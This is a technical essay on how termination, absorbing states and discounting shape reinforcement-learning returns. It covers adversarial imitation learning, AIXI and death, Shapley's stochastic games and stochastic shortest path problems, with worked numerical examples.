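In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. Adversarial imitation learning also trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. Let D be the probability the discriminator assigns to a step being the expert's. The agent's reward rises with D, so the agent is rewarded for behaving like the expert.

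Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, noticed that the usual reward formulas also contain a bonus for surviving or for ending. The algorithms implicitly gave zero reward after the end of a run. The formula −log(1 − D) is always positive, so it favoured long runs, since every extra step added to the total reward however badly the agent imitated. The formula log D favoured short runs because it is always negative and every extra step lowered the total.

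A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. Early in training, the agent's steps are so poor that the discriminator easily classifies them correctly, which makes most rewards negative. As a result, agents often learned to end the run early instead of imitating the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate the survival bonus with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. The expert never goes back to state 1, so a fully trained discriminator gives that step a reward of about zero.

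The step from 1 to 2 is half of each policy's steps, so D = 1/2. The step to the goal is half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the other policy's, so D = 2/3. With base-10 logarithms, the rewards are about 0.30 and 0.48. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 ≈ 0.77, and the route with the loop is worth about 1.06. The expert's route would be worth more only if the reward for the first step were below about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal. If these rewards stayed fixed, going back and forth between 1 and 2 forever would be worth about 15.

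The clearest experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls over. Kostrikov and colleagues left the discriminator untrained and fixed its output at 0.5 for every step, so the reward was constant and the agent saw no demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the expert's actions. On a task that consists mostly of staying upright, a good score may therefore be a poor measure of how well the agent has learned to imitate.

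The same formula failed in two simulated tasks where a robot arm had to reach a block or push one block next to another in as few steps as possible. The agent trained on 600 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality, with zero reward after the episode ended, and completely failed to learn the demonstrated behavior.

The fix is to have the discriminator score the end of a run as well. Kostrikov and colleagues extended every finished run, both the expert's and the agent's, with a step in an absorbing state (a terminal state that the process keeps re-entering). They also added a marker to the state that is 1 once the run is over and 0 before that. If the expert's runs end and the agent's do not, being finished looks like expert behaviour and gets a high reward. The reward for being finished is low if the agent's runs end because it keeps falling over. With this change the agent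 quickly learned the arm tasks. Separately, the new algorithm reused old experience, which cut the number of steps it needed about tenfold.

One could skip the repeated steps in the absorbing state and add their total, γ·r/(1 − γ), where r is now the learned reward for that state. Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable in practice. That is not very surprising, since at γ = 0.99 the formula multiplies any error in r by 99.

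### Later results on imitation

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on a much larger scale, training over 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying more than 50 design choices. In five of the tasks, the length of a run varied, and longer runs went with better behaviour. The always-positive formula did much better than the others on these tasks without absorbing states, but adding them removed this advantage, as we would expect if most of it had come from the survival bonus. Orsini and colleagues call explicit absorbing states crucial for tasks of variable length.

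The problem recurred in newer methods such as IQ-Learn, which learns values from demonstrations without a separate reward network and assumed that terminal states are worth zero. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) replaced the zero with r/(1 − γ), where r is a fixed high number for the expert's data and a fixed low one for the agent's. If these are +1 and −1, then at γ = 0.99 a terminal state is worth +100 in the expert's data and −100 in the agent's.

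Al-Hafez and colleagues compared IQ-Learn's rule with the corrected rule on a small task in which a moving point has to reach a green area, and entering a red area ends the run. The expert never enters the red area. The agent reached the goal consistently with the corrected rule but not with IQ-Learn's, which made the penalty for ending in the red area too small. The closed formula probably works better here than it did in 2018 because the rewards are fixed instead of learned, and because the method also clips the value estimates to the range that those rewards allow. *RAPID* (2025) uses this method to train drones that navigate at high speed by camera.

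A simpler remedy is to choose the sign of the bonus to suit the task. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) give some of the simulated robot arms in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* a reward of −1 at every step to make them finish the task as quickly as possible. A constant penalty in effect rewards the agent for ending the run, which does no harm if success is the only way to end it. On Hopper, the same penalty would reward the robot for falling over, because that also ends the run.

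### Death as a state with zero reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows the same effect in AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every environment that a program could describe and gives more weight to simpler ones. Some of these programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it makes no more observations and takes no more actions.

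The missing probability is equivalent to a death state that the agent never leaves and where it always receives zero reward. The proof assigns the missing probability to this state, which adds only zero-reward terms to the expected return, so every policy keeps its value. The agent therefore treats death as worth zero, although nobody specified that value in its design.

The agent's behavior then depends on the range of the other rewards. Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain death if one is available. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 changes death from the worst outcome to the best.

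Lowering every reward by the same amount can change which action is better, even if the rewards stay positive. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one in two chance each time of ending everything before the reward arrives. The weights on successive rewards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. Adding c to both rewards changes these values to 1 + c and (2 + c)/3, which makes the dangerous action better when c is below −1/2. With rewards of 0.4 and 1.4, for example, always taking action 1 is worth 0.40 and always taking action 2 is worth 0.47.

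Another difficulty for an agent that has to learn about its environment is that it never observes its own death. Suppose it compares two hypotheses that are identical except that one includes a 10% risk of death at every step. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9, so after 20 steps they are 12% of what they were. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows shrinks to zero, even if the true risk does not. It can still believe that other actions are deadly, because an agent that always stays away from a cliff learns nothing about whether a jump would kill it.

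Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, so that an agent destroys itself once it is able to. They concede that such an agent would be dangerous, and that it is hard to design a reasonably safe way for it to end itself.

The result also depends on reading the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two coincide, and think it just as natural to read the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. If an agent assumes the worst about whatever it cannot predict, shifting all the rewards by a constant no longer changes what it does. With rewards between 0 and 1, the worst continuation is 0 at every step, which is the same as death. With rewards between −1 and 0, it is −1 at every step, so the missing probability still counts as the worst outcome.

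## A game that may end after every round: discounting as a chance of stopping

A discount factor can also represent the probability that a task continues after each step. A distant reward is then worth less because the task may stop before the agent collects it. Lloyd Shapley analysed games of this kind in 1953, a few years before Bellman's and Howard's books, and his bound on their total rewards is the geometric bound in different notation.

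### Shapley's game

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced a game in which two players move between finitely many positions. In each position, both players choose at the same time from finitely many moves. The two moves determine a payment from player 2 to player 1 (a negative payment goes the other way), the probability that play stops, and the probability of each next position.

Shapley requires the stopping probability to be above zero for every position and every pair of moves. There are only finitely many combinations, so the smallest stopping probability, s, is also above zero. Let M be the size of the largest payment.

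The first payment is at most M. The second round takes place with probability at most 1 − s, the third with probability at most (1 − s)², and so on. The expected total is therefore at most

M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + … = M/s.

With γ = 1 − s, the bound M/s becomes M/(1 − γ), the same bound as for discounted rewards. Payments here are not discounted, though, so a payment in round 500 counts in full if the game gets that far. A discounted return cannot exceed R_max/(1 − γ) on any run, but M/s limits only the expected total, so a long game can pay out more.

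As an example, take a game with a single position, in which each player shows heads or tails. If the coins match, player 2 pays 1 and the game stops with probability 1/2. If they differ, nobody pays and the game stops with probability 1/10. Here M = 1 and s = 0.1, so the game is worth at most 10 to player 1. Let v be its exact value. If the game continues, it is worth v again, so a match is worth 1 + 0.5v and a mismatch 0.9v. By symmetry each player should show heads half the time, so v is the average of these two amounts, which gives v = 5/3.

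Shapley's general method starts with a guess for the value of every position. It adds the expected value of the next position to each payment, solves the resulting one-round game, and uses the answer as the new guess. Starting from 0, the coin game gives 0.5, 0.85, 1.095 and so on, approaching 5/3. The method always works because the update is a contraction like the Bellman update, with 1 − s in place of γ. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) goes through the proof. Each player also has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current position.

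*Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) credits Shapley with the first general model of a game that changes as it is played. If player 2 has only one move in every position of Shapley's game, player 1 faces an ordinary MDP with a terminal state.

### Why the two totals agree

Suppose an MDP has bounded rewards, and after every step the task stops with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. The agent adds up its rewards without discounting.

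It reaches step t only if the task has survived t chances to stop, which has probability γ^t. Stopping is independent of the states and actions, so the reward at step t contributes γ^t times its expected value in a task that never stops. Adding up these contributions gives

E[R₀] + γE[R₁] + γ²E[R₂] + …

which is the expected discounted return. This holds for every policy, so the two tasks also have the same optimal policies.

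Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, trace the result to a 1970 book by Derman and prove it in a different way. They average over the final step, which is step m with probability γ^m(1 − γ), and then group the terms that contain the same reward.

The Bellman equation shows the equivalence too. Add a terminal state worth zero, send the agent there with probability 1 − γ from everywhere, and multiply all the other transition probabilities by γ. The value of a state becomes

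V(s) = r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s, a, s′)·V(s′) + (1 − γ)·0,

which is the discounted equation with a zero added. At γ = 0.9, for example, replacing worn machines has a value of 5.34 from a good machine. An owner who doesn't discount, but who has a 10% chance of going out of business after every step, also expects to earn 5.34.

Under this interpretation, the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), equals the expected number of steps. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) calls it a mistake to think of discounted tasks as having an infinite horizon. That seems too strong. An endless discounted task and an undiscounted one that may stop after every step have the same expected totals, so we can't use those totals to decide which description is true.

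### The same mean with a different spread

Ribera Borrell and colleagues point out that the equivalence holds only in expectation. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step and γ = 0.99. The discounted return is 100 on every run. The randomly stopped total equals the number of steps, which has a mean of 100 and a variance of γ/(1 − γ)² = 9,900, so its standard deviation is about 99.5. Half of the runs end within 69 steps, the half-life from the earlier table, and about one in twenty lasts more than 298 steps.

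The stopped total still varies more than the discounted return when the rewards are random. If a coin flip decides whether each reward is 0 or 2, the discounted return has a variance of 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50 and a standard deviation of about 7, while the stopped total has a standard deviation of 100. Discounting reduces the variance because multiplying a reward by γ^t multiplies its variance by γ^(2t). *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making* (2019) sets out a formula due to Sobel that extends this to any finite Markov process whose rewards depend only on the state. The formula is a Bellman equation for the variance, with γ² in place of γ.

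The difference matters to anyone who cares about risk. Suppose the choice is between 90 now and the stream of 1s. An agent that maximises the expected total takes the stream in both versions. The discounted stream carries no risk, but the stopped stream totals less than 90 on 59% of runs, so a cautious agent might well prefer the 90 to the stopped stream.

An experimenter would need about 9,900 randomly stopped runs to estimate the mean of 100 with a standard error of 1. A single discounted run, cut off once the tail is negligible, gives the mean directly.

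### When nobody knows the hazard

The proof also assumes that the hazard, the chance of stopping at each step, is constant and known. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) call this a strong assumption. Building on work by the biologist Sozou, they show that an agent unsure of the hazard should use non-geometric weights.

Suppose the hazard is either 1% or 20% per step, and the agent considers both equally likely. Its chance of surviving the first step is the average of 0.99 and 0.8, or 0.895. If the agent is still running after 20 steps, the hazard is almost certainly 1%, and the agent's chance of surviving the next step is 0.987. The one-step discount is steep at first and becomes milder, as with hyperbolic weights.

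If the agent can have a reward of 100 now or 110 one step later, it takes the 100, because 110 × 0.895 is only 98.5. If the same choice is 20 steps away, it plans to wait, because it will face the choice only if it has survived that long, and 110 × 0.987 is 108.6. Twenty steps later it still wants to wait, since surviving has changed its estimate of the hazard as it expected. So uncertainty about the hazard can explain why someone answers the two questions differently, but not why they would change their plan, unless they forget what they learned from surviving.

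An uncertain hazard can also make the expected total infinite. If the agent considers every survival probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, it survives t steps with probability 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic weight with k = 1. This probability approaches zero, so the task is certain to stop eventually. But the weights have an infinite sum, so the expected number of steps and the expected total of a constant reward are both infinite. Very small hazards are unlikely under this belief, but they produce runs long enough to make the average infinite. Shapley avoids the problem by requiring a minimum stopping probability.

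A weaker condition is sometimes enough for a finite sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the survival probability 1/(1 + t/β)^α when the belief about the hazard is a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β. Used as weights, these probabilities have a finite sum if α is above 1, meaning the belief gives little probability to hazards near zero.

### When actions change the hazard

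Suppose a delivery drone earns 1 per trip if it flies slowly and 2 if it flies fast. It crashes after 1% of slow trips and 4% of fast ones, and a crash ends the task. Always flying slowly earns 1/0.01 = 100 on average, and always flying fast earns 2/0.04 = 50. But if we leave out the crashes and apply the same discount factor γ to both, flying fast is worth twice as much as flying slowly for every γ, so no fixed discount factor can represent a crash risk that depends on speed.

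The discount has to depend on the action, with 0.99 for a slow trip and 0.96 for a fast one. Shapley's game already allowed for this because its stopping probabilities depend on the moves. The game uses the single number s only in its bound.

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) makes the discount a function γ(s, a, s′) of the current state, the action and the next state, with values from 0 to 1. The weight of a later reward is the product of the discounts of all the transitions before it. A constant function gives ordinary discounting. A discount of 0 ends the task, because all rewards after that transition have zero weight.

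White's simplest example has three squares in a row. The agent starts on square 1, moves left or right, and gets −1 per step. Moving right from square 3 finishes the task. The usual model adds a terminal state. White instead sends the agent from square 3 straight back to square 1, and gives that transition a discount of 0 and all others a discount of 1. The values are the same as in the usual model, and no extra state is needed.

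Attaching the discount to states would not work here. If arriving on square 1 always had a discount of 0, moving left from square 2 would also end the count. Going left would then appear to take 1 step, when it actually takes 4 (one step back and three more to finish). Going right takes 2 steps, so the agent would turn back and never finish.

White found the same failure in a simulated taxi that must pick up and drop off a passenger. The taxi receives a penalty of 1 for each step except a successful pickup or drop-off, and an extra turning penalty that doubles once the passenger is on board. When the discount was 0 at the pickup point with a passenger on board, the taxi picked up the passenger and then kept driving away and coming back, because each time it came back, the discount cut off the penalties still to come.

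Attaching the discount of 0 to the pickup itself fixed this, but the taxi then ignored which way it would be facing afterwards, and one delivery had a total cost of 8.0. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup, which White calls soft termination, a tenth of the later costs counted, and the taxi chose an approach with a total cost of 7.7. Here the discount splits a task into parts. It clearly isn't a survival probability, since nothing stops the taxi at the pickup.

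If discounts of 1 are allowed, the total may not be finite. White proves that a policy's values are well defined in a finite environment if the policy keeps returning to transitions with a discount below 1. Pitis's axioms support a slightly more general version and allow factors above 1, which can't be survival probabilities.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses an artificial chance of stopping to make an agent respect limits. When a simulated walker exceeds a limit on speed, joint torque or muscle use, the method lowers the probability of continuing, α(s, a). It multiplies the current reward by α and uses γα as the discount. The walker can carry on, but the method discounts its rewards as if the run had probably ended.

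As in the grid, adding a constant to every reward then creates an incentive to survive. The walker's reward is 1 minus a measure of effort, so the 1 already provides this incentive. On a simulated body with 90 muscles, one version of the method matched the best gait realism of an existing specialised method. It reached its best result after 21 million steps, while the existing method took 90 million to reach its own.

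### Does a discount factor represent survival?

Textbooks and surveys often justify discounting by the chance that the task will end. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the discount factor generally reflects a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at the next step. In its example, steps last 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.95 corresponds to about 2 seconds.

Most discount factors are hard to defend if they are read literally as the chance of continuing after each step. Few people who train a robot with γ = 0.95 at 10 steps per second expect it to break down after an average of 2 seconds. If it fails once every 1,000 hours on average, it takes 36 million steps between failures, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.99999997. Designers choose a smaller γ because planning with one that close to 1 is very slow, which may be a good reason but is unrelated to how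 likely the robot is to break down.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, usefully distinguish inherent from artificial discounting. Discounting is inherent if γ describes something in the environment, such as an interest rate or the risk that someone shuts a robot down. It is artificial, and part of the solution method, if γ is there only to keep the sum of rewards finite or to help the algorithm. They warn that a constant γ may misrepresent termination that depends on states or actions.

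The survival argument supports a particular γ if someone has estimated the hazard, the hazard is roughly constant, the agent can't influence it, and only the expected total matters. For example, γ = 0.99 per month is reasonable for a shop with a 1% chance each month of losing its lease. The factor has to change with the length of a step. If a robot's steps become half as long, 0.95 has to become √0.95 ≈ 0.975 to describe the same hazard per unit of time.

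If stopping always brings a fixed payment E, every policy gains exactly E, because the task is certain to stop, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking can change if the payment depends on where the agent was when the task stopped, or if the agent can affect whether it stops at all.

Designers can also count the same risk twice. If a simulator already ends 1% of the drone's slow trips in a crash, setting γ = 0.99 to represent crashes lowers the combined factor to 0.9801. The value of always flying slowly then falls from 100 to about 50.

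### Games that never stop

The bound M/s does not apply if the stopping probability can be zero. If the coin game never stops, Player 1 wins 1/2 per round on average, so the expected total is infinite. Gillette studied games with zero stopping probabilities in 1957, and *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (Hoffman and Karp, 1966) gave an algorithm for solving games in which play never ends.

Researchers turned to the average payment per round, which is 1/2 in the coin game. *Two-Player Stochastic Games I* describes a demanding version of this criterion, due to Aumann and Maschler. The game stops after n rounds, and the players compete over the average payment in those rounds. The value of this game must approach a limit as n grows, and a single strategy must be close to optimal for every large n.

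Bewley and Kohlberg proved that the values converge if there are finitely many positions and moves. Mertens and Neyman, in *Stochastic games have a value*, then proved that such games have a value even without discounting or stopping. The question is much harder with infinitely many positions, and *Random Zero-Sum Dynamic Games on Infinite Directed Graphs* describes positive results as scarce.

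## A pursuit that must end: undiscounted tasks with a guaranteed terminal state

Shapley's bound relies on a chance of stopping at every step. Many tasks have no such chance because they can end only after the agent reaches a terminal state. Their total reward can still be finite without discounting, as in the original example, a chase.

In 1962, Eaton and Zadeh asked how a pursuer should move to intercept a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time. They treated the positions of the pursuer and the target as a single state, so the goal is fixed even though the target moves. The goal is any state in which the two positions coincide. Later authors studied the same problem as the "first passage problem" and as "transient programming". Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis counted three existing names when they introduced the one now used, "stochastic shortest path problem", in *An Analysis of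 Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991).

In an ordinary shortest path problem, the goal is to find the shortest route through a network to a destination. In the stochastic version, each move has a random outcome, so the goal is to minimize the expected total cost, where a cost is a reward with its sign flipped. In the pursuit, every step has a cost of 1 until the pursuer catches the target.

For example, suppose a pursuer and its target are on a ring of five squares. At each step the target moves one square clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability. At the same moment the pursuer moves one square or waits. The chase ends when both land on the same square, and swapping places doesn't count. Only the distance between them matters, so the 25 pairs of positions reduce to three states: 0, 1 and 2.

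At distance 2, moving towards the target catches it with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the distance at 2. At distance 1, moving towards the target never catches it, because the pursuer stays one square behind if the target moves away and swaps places with it if the target comes closer. Waiting is better here because it catches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise leads to distance 2.

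"Always move towards the target" is therefore an improper policy. It succeeds from distance 2, but a proper policy must reach the end with probability one from every starting state. "Wait at distance 1 and approach at distance 2" is proper and takes 2 steps on average from either distance. No policy is faster, because no action has a better than even chance of ending the chase.

### A bound on the expected duration

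Suppose that under some policy the task ends within n steps with probability at least p, whichever state it starts from. The chance that it is still running after n steps is then at most 1 − p. If it is still running, the same bound applies to the next n steps, because it holds from every state. So the chance that the task is still running after 2n steps is at most (1 − p)², and after kn steps it is at most (1 − p)^k.

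The expected duration is the sum, over t = 0, 1, 2, …, of the probability that the task is still running after t steps. Group these probabilities into blocks of n. Each one in the first block is at most 1, each one in the second is at most 1 − p, and so on. This gives

expected duration ≤ n + n(1 − p) + n(1 − p)² + … = n/p.

No reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, so the expected total lies between −R_max·n/p and +R_max·n/p. Course notes from UC Santa Barbara sum costs over the same blocks. If a task stops with probability 1 − γ at every step, then n = 1 and p = 1 − γ, and the bound becomes the familiar R_max/(1 − γ). As in Shapley's game, the bound applies to the expected total, and a single run can exceed it.

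If the number of states is finite, every proper policy that depends only on the current state has such an n and p. Let n be the number of non-terminal states. From each of them, the policy can reach a terminal state by some route, which has at most n steps once any loops are removed. The policy follows this shortened route with positive probability, and the smallest of these n probabilities can serve as p.

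This choice of n can give a very loose bound. Suppose a climber has to climb ten rungs, and each attempt at a rung succeeds with probability 1/2. The climb takes 20 attempts on average. With n = 10, all ten attempts have to succeed, so p is 1/1,024 and the bound is 10,240. With n = 20, p is about 0.59 and the bound is 34.

The same argument can cover all policies at once. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare assume that termination is "inevitable", meaning that after some fixed number of steps, every policy has a nonzero chance of having ended. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many ways to act over that many steps, so a single p works for all of them. The pursuit fails this condition because a pursuer that always chases can go on forever.

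### When some policies never end

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis showed that we can allow improper policies as long as they are bad enough. Their main conditions, for a finite number of states, are:

- At least one policy is proper.
- Every improper policy has an infinite total cost from at least one state.

The set of actions should also be finite or satisfy a technical condition instead. The pursuit meets all these requirements, because a chase that never ends incurs a penalty of 1 at every step, forever. The 4×3 grid also meets them when the reward for an ordinary step is negative. In a network without randomness, the two conditions require every place to have a route to the destination and every loop to have positive length.

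Under these conditions, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove most of the results that hold with discounting. With γ = 1 and the terminal state's value fixed at zero, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, which gives the lowest expected cost from each state. Value iteration converges to it from any starting values, and some proper policy is optimal. Earlier general theory required the costs to be all non-negative or all non-positive, but these results also hold when some costs are positive and others negative.

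The uniqueness proof shows why improper policies have to be infinitely costly. Suppose a finite list of costs C solves the Bellman equation, and take a policy that picks a minimising action in every state. Applying the equation k times gives

C(s) = expected cost of the first k steps + expected value of C at the state reached after k steps.

The last term stays bounded, because C is a finite list. If the policy were improper, the first term would grow without limit from some state, which is impossible, so the policy is proper. The last term then shrinks to zero, since C is zero at the terminal state, and C(s) is this policy's expected cost. For any other proper policy, the same calculation holds with "at most" in place of "equals", so C is the lowest expected cost that any proper policy achieves and is therefore unique.

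Policy iteration is another way to find the best policy. It computes the costs of the current policy, switches each state to the action that looks best under those costs, and repeats. If it starts with a proper policy, every later policy is proper too. Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, point out that choosing actions uniformly at random is an easy proper policy to start with if every state has some route to the end.

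On the ring, a pursuer that picks at random among its three moves takes 6 steps on average from either distance. If it first waits at distance 1 and then moves at random, it takes 1 + ½ × 6 = 4 steps on average, compared with 7 for either other first move. At distance 2, approaching first also takes 4 steps on average, compared with 7 for the alternatives. One round of policy iteration therefore finds the best policy, which is to wait at distance 1 and approach at distance 2, and a second round changes nothing.

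### How quickly value iteration converges

With discounting, each update shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Without discounting, the largest error may not shrink at every update, even when every policy is proper. Suppose state A always leads to state B, and B always leads to the end. If the estimate for A is correct and the estimate for B is off by 1, then updating both states makes B correct and puts A off by 1, so the largest error is still 1.

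The solution is to allow larger gaps in states further from the end. Let v(s) be the longest expected duration from state s under any policy. Whatever the agent does in s, the expected remaining duration one step later is at most v(s) − 1. If every gap is at most d·v(s), then after an update the gap at s is at most d·(v(s) − 1), or d·(1 − 1/v(s)) as a fraction of v(s). In the example, v is 2 at A and 1 at B, so the largest gap as a fraction of v falls from 1 to 1/2.

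The update is therefore a contraction in this weighted measure, with a factor of at most 1 − 1/v_max, where v_max is the largest v(s), the longest expected duration. MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.231 Dynamic Programming Lecture 17* gives essentially this proof. In a discounted problem the factor is γ, which equals 1 − 1/H, where H is the effective horizon, so v_max plays the same role here as H does there.

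If some policies are improper, v can be infinite and the argument fails. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an example with one state besides the terminal state. The agent can stay at a cost of 1 or leave at a cost of 2, so the update replaces the guess C with the smaller of 1 + C and 2. Guesses of −10 and −11 become −9 and −10, so the gap between them is still 1, and no choice of weights makes it shrink.

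Value iteration still reaches the right answer, 2, but the number of updates grows in proportion to the initial error. It needs 12 updates starting from −10 and 1,002 starting from −1,000. With a contraction factor of 0.9, an initial error 100 times as large would add only 44 updates.

Policy iteration can also become slower without a discount. Guillot and Stauffer cite proofs that, for a fixed discount factor, the number of rounds it needs grows at most polynomially with the number of states and actions, while some undiscounted problems take exponentially many. These are worst cases, and Guillot and Stauffer still recommend both methods for medium-sized problems.

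### Loops that cost nothing

The condition on improper policies may look like a technicality, but a single free loop is enough to break the theory. In another example from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, an agent in state 2 can end the task for a reward of 1 or move to state 3 for nothing. From state 3 it can only move back to state 2, also for nothing. The Bellman equations are

V(2) = max(1, V(3)) and V(3) = V(2).

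Any number from 1 upwards solves them, although the best possible return is 1. If value iteration starts with a value of 5 for both states, the values never change. Moving on then scores 5 and ending the task scores only 1, so the agent goes round the loop forever and gets no reward. Even with the correct values, the two actions tie at 1, and an agent that always breaks the tie by moving on never collects the reward.

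A discount factor below 1 removes the tie, because the reward is worth only γ² after one trip round the loop. A small penalty per step also removes it. Without either, many problems about when to stop have this form, such as deciding when to sell a house if waiting is free.

Sometimes the best policy never reaches the terminal state. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, analyse a single state that the agent can stay in for free or leave at a cost. Suppose someone can keep a bank account open for nothing or pay 5 to close it. The lowest cost is 0, but the Bellman equation C = min(C, 5) holds for every C up to 5. Value iteration that starts at 10 drops to 5 and stays there. Policy iteration that starts with closing the account may also keep that policy.

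Bertsekas and Yu add a small cost δ to every step. Keeping the account open forever then has infinite cost, so the 1991 conditions hold and the only solution is 5 + δ. In general, a proper policy's extra cost is δ times its expected duration, and this goes to zero as δ does. The method therefore finds the best policy among those that finish. This is what a pursuer wants, but it is wrong for the account holder, who would do better never to close the account.

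Value iteration can reach the same answer without a δ. It converges to the best proper policy's costs whenever the starting costs are at least that high and the true lowest costs are finite. In terms of rewards, this means starting with pessimistic values. In the free loop, starting from zero gives the correct value of 1.

If costs can have either sign, even the true costs may violate the Bellman equation. Suppose the total cost so far of an endless run alternates between 1 and 0. Bertsekas and Yu would assign the run a cost of 1, the highest level that the expected total keeps returning to. Suppose also that a coin flip decides whether this run starts immediately or one step later. Either way the run has a cost of 1, so the Bellman equation gives 1 for the state before the flip. But the total for the immediate run is 1 whenever the total for the delayed run is 0, and vice versa, so the expected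 total stays at 1/2, which is the state's true cost.

Guillot and Stauffer showed in 2017 that zero-cost loops cause no problem if the aim is only to find the best policy that reaches the terminal state. If every state has a route to the terminal state and no way of cycling through states has a negative expected cost, there is an optimal proper policy that needs neither randomness nor memory. A computer can check both conditions efficiently.

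### Certain to end, but infinite on average

A task that ends with probability one can still have an expected total that is not finite. The duration bound guarantees a finite expected total for a fixed proper policy when there are finitely many states, but with infinitely many states there may be no single n and p that work for all of them.

The standard example is a symmetric random walk. A token starts at 0 on an endless line of squares and moves one square left or right with equal probability at each step. The first step takes it one square from 0, and the task ends when it returns to 0.

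To see how long the return takes, we can add a second stopping point at distance N. From distance k, the token reaches N before 0 with probability k/N, and it takes k(N − k) steps on average to reach one or the other. Both formulas give the right values at 0 and N. In between, k/N is the average of its values at k − 1 and k + 1, and k(N − k) is 1 more than the average of its values at those two points, because each move adds one step.

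From distance 1, the token therefore reaches N before 0 with probability 1/N, and it reaches one of 0 and N after N − 1 steps on average. As N grows, 1/N approaches zero, so the token is certain to return to 0. But the return takes at least N − 1 steps on average for every N, so its expected duration is infinite.

Suppose a one-dimensional random walk steps left or right with equal probability, earns a reward of 1 per step, and ends when it returns to its start. Almost every run has a finite total, but the expected total is infinite because the probability of a long walk falls too slowly. Half of all walks return after two steps, but about 8% have not returned after 100 steps, and 0.8% have not returned after 10,000. In a task with finitely many states, under a proper policy, the probability of not having finished would shrink at least geometrically. Discounting also makes the expected total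 finite, and with γ = 0.99 it is about 14.

Unbounded state spaces are common, since a queue can keep growing, and so can the text written by a language model that ends its own answers. For such problems, Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, changes the definition so that a policy is proper at a state only if its expected number of steps and expected cost from there are both finite. The random walk doesn't meet this condition. Some earlier authors required a single limit on the expected number of steps from all starting states, which excludes even a token that walks straight home, because it takes longer the further out it starts.

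### The blackmailer's problem

A task can have no limit on what a policy can earn, even with only one state besides the end and rewards of at most 1. In the blackmailer's problem, which the MIT lecture covers, a blackmailer demands an amount u at each step, where 0 < u ≤ 1. The blackmailer gains u, and then with probability u² the victim refuses to continue and the task ends.

If the blackmailer always demands the same u, the expected total V satisfies V = u + (1 − u²)V, so V = 1/u. Demanding 1 gives a total of 1, demanding 0.1 gives 10, and demanding 0.01 gives 100. Each of these policies is proper and has a finite total, but the totals have no upper limit, so no fixed demand is best.

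The duration bound still holds for each policy, with n = 1 and p = u², but p can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no single bound covers all the policies. If demands had to be multiples of 0.01, the number of actions would be finite and 0.01 would be the best demand. Allowing a demand of 0 would not help, because demanding nothing forever is an improper policy with a total of zero, which breaks the condition on improper policies.

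A blackmailer can do better by varying the demand than by repeating any fixed one. Suppose the demands are 1/4, 1/8, 1/12, 1/16 and so on, and the victim refuses each with probability equal to its square. The demands add up to infinity, but the refusal probabilities add up to only about 0.1. With probability about 0.9 the victim never refuses, and the blackmailer's total grows without limit.

This policy has an infinite expected total because it may never end, but a policy that is certain to end can also have an infinite expected total. Suppose the blackmailer picks u at random between 0 and 1 once, at the start, and keeps it. The victim eventually refuses, whatever u is. The expected total is the average of 1/u for u between 0 and 1, which is infinite, just as the expected number of steps was infinite for an agent unsure of its chance of survival.

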